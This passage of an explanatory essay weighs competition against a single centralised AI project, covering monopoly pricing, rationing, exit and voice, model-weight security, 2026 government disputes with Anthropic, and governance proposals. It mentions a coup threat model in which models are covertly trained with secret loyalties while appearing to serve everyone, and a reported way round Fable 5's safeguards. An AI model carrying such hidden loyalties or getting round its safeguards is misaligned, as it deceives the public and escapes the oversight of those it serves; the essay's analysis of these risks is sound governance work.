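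A monopolist could charge even more. If a 1% price rise loses a seller e% of its sales, the seller's most profitable price is e/(e − 1) times the cost of supply. In the example, e is 1.5 at the monopolist's price, so it charges three times its cost. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary short-run estimates of e are just above 1, and at 1.1 a monopolist would charge eleven times its cost. Customers have more ways to economise in the long run, so the actual markup would probably be smaller.

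Several frontier developers operate in today's market, which favours Goldstein and Salib's view. But they depend partly on investors' money, so nobody yet knows how many could survive on what customers pay.

A government could manage a natural monopoly without making it a planner, either by regulating its prices, as with many utilities, or by asking companies to bid for the right to supply a product the government has specified. Goldstein and Salib oppose both for AI, because even the best experts disagree about where the technology is heading and nobody can specify the right product in advance. They would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

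### Choosing products without rivals

A planner could still learn from sales, but it could not tell satisfied customers from those who stayed only because there was no rival to switch to. Sales revenue also understates what a product is worth, so a planner relying on it might reject a model worth training, like the $600 one in the earlier compute example. It could instead repeat Brynjolfsson and colleagues' experiment with real money, paying randomly chosen users to go without a service for a month. This would show roughly what the service is worth in total, but it works only for services people already use.

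### Rationing, auctions and resellers

The planner must also decide whom to serve when it is short of chips or limits access for safety. Suppose it can serve only 4 million of the 10 million people who would use the service if it were free.

| How the planner fills the places | Average value to those served | Surplus before training |
|---|---|---|
| Free, by lottery among all 10 million | $5 | $12 million |
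| At $2, by lottery among the 8 million who would pay it | $6 | $16 million |
| By auction | $8 | $24 million |

Rationing protects people who cannot pay, and a planner can improve on a lottery by, for example, putting hospitals ahead of game studios. But requests for a free service don't show how strongly people want it, just as users' comparisons of chatbot answers don't show how strongly they prefer one answer. The planner has to guess this from categories, and an unusual user may not fit any of them. Rationing also hides demand for variety, because nobody can offer to pay extra for a version that suits them better. Competing developers already ration to some extent by limiting subscribers' weekly use.

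An auction shows how much people will pay, although wealth inflates some bids. Here the price would be $6, the same as the monopolist's. If more chips arrived, however, the planner would fill the new places and the price would fall, whereas the monopolist would still serve only 4 million. Auctions preserve less variety than an open market, because people can bid only for what the planner puts on sale. They also suit large firms better than people with occasional questions, and a large firm might buy places just to keep them from its competitors.

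Licensed resellers would preserve more variety. The planner would sell access wholesale to competing firms, which would build products on its models and find their own customers. Resellers already exist, and Zhu describes a model that was on sale at three prices at once, including resellers' prices. The planner would see how much access each firm bought but not why the firm's customers wanted it, and firms would have reason not to disclose this. They could offer different products and prices, but only with models the planner had chosen to train. A firm that lost its licence would have no other supplier.

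Resellers can also raise prices. If a profit-seeking controller sold through a single reseller, it would charge the reseller $6, and the reseller would charge users $8. Only 2 million people would subscribe, and the surplus before training costs would fall to $14 million. A benevolent planner could avoid this by charging $2 wholesale and licensing enough firms to keep their markups small.

A planner could combine these methods by giving everyone a small free allowance, auctioning capacity for heavy use and licensing resellers to develop specialised products. It could also take paid orders from resellers for models it had not yet trained, which would give it some of the information that rival developers now get by risking their own money.

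## Power, security and arrangements in between

A planner will sometimes pursue the wrong objective, whether it wrote that objective down or learned it from data. Someone then has to notice and make it change course. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of doing this. Dissatisfied customers or employees can leave for a rival (*exit*) or stay and complain (*voice*).

When AI developers compete, their users can leave as well as complain. If a company trains its assistant to recommend its partners' products over better ones, users who notice can switch, and the company then loses money even if its managers ignore every complaint. Researchers can leave too, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. But people harmed by an AI they don't use can't protect themselves by switching, and switching doesn't help users when every developer makes the same mistake.

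A single project has no domestic rival, so people who object to its decisions are left mostly with voice. Users can complain, staff can report problems, and courts and legislators can intervene, but these work only if rules require the project to respond. Those rules might stop working if the project has the most capable AI in the country, for instance because its auditors can no longer understand its work or because the government has come to depend on it. A learned objective weakens voice further if the planner uses it to judge complaints. In the earlier compute example, the planner whose objective left out safety testing counted the better plan as a loss of $151. If customers could leave for a rival, their departures would at least give the planner evidence that it could not dismiss by applying its objective.

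### The case against a single Western project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), published by the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western project, in practice an American one, with several. They look at racing, the concentration of power and the security of the models.

A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled compute could extend the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own developers in response. Suppose the United States leads by nine months and gains six more by merging. The lead would grow to eleven months if China gained four from its own merger, but shrink to seven if China gained eight. Bureaucracy and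 lost innovation could also slow the American project. A government that had centralised AI to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

The effect on power is clearer. A single project would control more resources than any one company does now and would work more closely with the government. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. The project could also keep its best models to itself, whereas a company that does so today risks losing customers to a rival that sells its own. The worst outcome Forethought considers is a coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power permanently. The group might give the models *secret loyalties* by covertly training them to serve one person or faction while appearing to serve everyone.

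Careful design could reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and it could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought considers such limits less robust than competition, because leaders can reverse a policy, while a company that stops serving its customers loses them to rivals whatever its policy is.

The authors' best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Their guess also depends on their estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. They have not modelled how to weigh this risk against that of a coup. Someone who expected a much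 higher risk from misalignment, and thought a single project would reduce it, could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer centralisation.

Competition also does not guarantee that exit will last. Once AI can do most AI research, the leading company might pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell rivals its older models outright, such as those trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best.

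### More projects, more chances of disaster

Some critics reply that every additional project is another chance to build a dangerous system. If each of five projects independently had a 2% chance of building a system that causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

This calculation depends on the number of systems, not the number of owners. A single project that trained five different kinds of model to keep the benefits of variety would also have five chances of something going wrong. It would be safer than five companies only if it tested each model more carefully or stopped all five when one went wrong. A single owner could order such a stop more easily than five companies could agree on one.

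Another objection is that strong regulation is a form of centralisation. Forethought expects that regulation could limit the worst effects of racing between American companies, which makes competition look less dangerous. But if a regulator had to approve every large training run, it would set the pace of the whole industry. If it misjudged the danger, no domestic developer could act on a better estimate.

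A regulator would still have less power than a single project. It could forbid a model but not have one built for its own purposes, and it would not own the systems that someone planning a coup would need. The objection does show that the choice between one project and several is too simple, since a government can centralise some decisions and leave the rest to competition.

### Keeping the models from thieves

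A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards.

Having several developers gives thieves several targets. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. Even if a single project attracted more determined attackers and its chance rose to 30%, a theft would still be less likely than with five companies. However, a theft from the single project could do more damage if pooled compute had made its model more capable.

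Forethought likewise expects a single project's model weights to be harder to steal but a more tempting target. China has great resources and would have a strong motive to keep trying, so centralisation might do more to stop criminals and smaller states than to stop China.

The RAND Corporation has defined five levels of protection for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. He says protection against the most capable states might require companies to vet employees' finances and private lives, ban personal devices and have people work in windowless rooms. These measures would slow research and drive away staff, so he thinks companies are unlikely to adopt them unless the government helps them and requires the same of their competitors. A government could therefore impose a common security rule without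 merging the companies.

Security can also make mistakes harder to correct. A researcher whose work is secret cannot easily describe a problem to outsiders or show a new employer what she has done. Belfield notes that secrecy contributed to Cold War panics such as the American fear of a "missile gap", because fewer people could check the claims behind them. He suggests protecting whistleblowers and strengthening oversight by Congress and the courts.

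### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Two disputes in 2026 suggest what objectives a state might bring to AI development. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and to be sure of complying, the company had to disable both models for everyone.

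ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government vetting of new models.

The Commerce Department did not explain the danger in its letter. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that by then Anthropic had promised to address security risks and work with officials on standards for future models.

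The government put preventing misuse ahead of users' access to the models. That may have been right, since a model that helps attackers can harm many people who never use it. But because the letter gave no details, outsiders could not tell whether the danger justified the shutdown.

Customers could meanwhile use Anthropic's older models or switch to a rival. Under a single project, the same order could have cut everyone off from the most advanced AI. But being able to switch protects customers less when a government acts on several companies at once. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that officials had approved, though it objected to making such a process the long-term default.

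The government reversed its decision after 18 days of talks, so voice can work too. Anthropic's engineers could examine the government's evidence, and the company was independent enough to dispute it in public. Engineers in a state project would have the same expertise but might not be free to object.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of the company's technology. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

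The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation in August. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They also found that the Pentagon had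 acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public statements.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that, by the majority's reasoning, even a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might count as a risk. It adds that the California court has permanently blocked the designation before it, while the one the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force.

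In June the government objected that Fable's restrictions were too easy to bypass. The Pentagon's complaint about Claude was that it could not remove the model's restrictions. Both complaints make sense if the state's main aim is to decide who uses AI and for what. If the state pursued that aim through a single project, limits like Anthropic's would last only as long as officials wanted them or the law required them.

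The Pentagon has a serious argument too. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, and commanders need to know that a supplier won't change a system they rely on. Competition let the Pentagon look for another supplier, and it let Anthropic keep its limits and survive the loss of a customer. Anthropic's reported valuation rose to more than $900 billion after the ban.

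Both cases involve a single administration and a company it was already fighting, so they are weak evidence of what other governments would do. A national project might outlast several administrations, and each could give it different objectives.

### Which decisions to centralise

Several proposals centralise some decisions and leave others to competing developers.

| Arrangement | Who trains the most advanced models | Who sets the pace of research | Who chooses products and prices |
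|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | Several developers | Each developer, up to a shared limit | Each developer |
| Cautious public competitor | Several developers, one of them public | Each developer | Each developer |
| Companies with shareholders worldwide | One or more companies | The companies, within government rules | The companies |
| Partnership of allied states and companies | Eventually one project | Mainly the American government | The partnership |
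| Shared base models | One project | The project | Many companies |
| Single project with internal safeguards | One project | The project, if its board agrees | The project |

A common rule, such as Larsen and Dean's cap on compute for capability research, preserves the most competition for the safety it could bring. Developers still choose their products and prices, and users and staff can still leave. Progress would be somewhat slower, and society would miss any discovery that needed more compute than the cap allows. Gan's model suggests that such a rule could reduce risk far more than restraint by one company. It could fail if companies relabelled their research, foreign developers ignored it or officials set the cap too high. Forethought mentions a similar rule under which a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. This would be harder to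 evade by relabelling research but would give the central body more discretion.

A government could run one laboratory as a cautious public competitor, leaving private developers free to act as they do now. The laboratory would move more slowly than they do, test more thoroughly and publish what it learned. It would give users and researchers an alternative to private companies. Taxpayers would pay for it, and it would compete with those companies for chips and staff. The racing models described earlier differ on how much rivals would slow down in response, so most of the danger might remain. The laboratory could also fall so far behind that others ignored it, or come under political pressure to catch up. A government that both regulated the industry and owned a competitor might also favour its own laboratory.

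### Shares for the whole world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes keeping development in companies but inviting people and governments everywhere to buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. The proposal works with one company or several, and Bostrom does not favour either. Having several would keep most of today's competition, while having only one would leave customers with no competitor to switch to, although investors could still sell their shares.

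He argues this would be fairer than a national project. An American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. Even if all Americans had equal stakes, its ownership would score about 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. Worldwide share ownership, though very unequal, scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

These scores don't measure control well, because Bostrom would allow some shares to carry extra votes. In his illustration, each ordinary share has one vote and each share in a special class, which might go to founders, has 1,000. If the special class made up 1% of all shares, its owners would have 91% of the votes.

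Foreign investors would also need to trust the host government. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and even a remote switch with which a large enough group of countries could shut down the company's computers. A government that considered AI vital to its security might refuse to accept one. The Fable order shows how quickly a host can exclude foreigners from a model, and owning shares would not restore their access.

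Bostrom hopes the company and the government would check each other. But he expects AI to develop too fast for ordinary regulation, so officials might have to work inside the company. The closer they worked with its managers, the less independent each side would be. Widespread ownership would also give influential people in many countries a financial reason to resist a pause.

### Belfield's four institutions

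Belfield combines three sets of rules with a joint project. National regulators would examine training runs above a certain size, audit data centres and eventually decide which high-risk models companies could release. An international agency would monitor the regulators. An agreement on chips would allow only countries with certified regulation to import the most advanced ones. Under these rules, developers would remain separate but would need permission to start a large run or release a model.

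The fourth institution, the allied partnership, would go much further. If it went well, chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, which would end competition at the frontier among its members. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, but thinks a national project would be the most secure and a private one the most feasible. The rankings are his own judgement and don't show how large the differences are.

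The American government would probably make the partnership's decisions. It would consult its allies, who could withdraw if they disagreed. They would have some leverage, because Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential for making advanced chips. But a threat to leave is strongest before the ally has contributed what the project needs. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, and that the United States afterwards denied them access to the bomb.

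All four institutions depend on frontier training needing huge numbers of chips. If better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models on far fewer chips, or on computers scattered around the world, regulators would find the training much harder to detect. The partnership could also suffer delays and overspending, as the F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield uses as a model, notoriously has.

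### One project, many sellers

Forethought also describes a project that would do only safety testing and *pre-training*, the costly first stage that gives a model its general abilities. The project would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

These companies would compete much like the licensed resellers described earlier. A mistake in the shared model would affect every product, and customers unhappy with one seller could switch to another but would still depend on the project. The arrangement could also fail gradually if the project used its best models internally for longer and longer before sharing anything comparable.

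### A single project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI. She asks what would make a government project safer if it did, and proposes seven features:

- urgent reporting of dangers, with a protected way to dissent
- rules for pausing development
- a board with legal authority over major decisions
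- internal audits and a separate team to estimate risks
- a group to follow foreign projects and prepare for crises
- research on how to verify international agreements
- limits on AI systems that carry out AI research

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run in an emergency, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A model would also have to pass several checkpoints, including one before training and one before staff used it internally. At each checkpoint, its developers would present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to approve it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses would probably be necessary, because researchers do not yet know how to make a complete safety case for much more advanced models.

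Suppose a board has nine members and each has an independent 30% chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe model. A simple majority would approve the model about 10% of the time, and requiring a two-thirds majority would reduce that to about 2.5%. But if all nine relied on the same misleading report from the project's staff, the stricter rule would make little difference. This is why she wants auditors and risk estimates from people who are not managing the risks.

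The design removes almost all competition, though several teams would still try different approaches to safety. In return, the project could apply one standard for pausing without losing customers to a less careful domestic rival. It would still fear a foreign rival, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that this fear could tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive.

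Outside oversight would depend on how much the project revealed. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Bostrom notes that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt died. An oversight board with powers granted by Congress would be stronger than one appointed by the project's director. But if Congress and the president wanted a model badly enough, they could change the law or replace the board, and members who resigned in protest would have no rival project to join.
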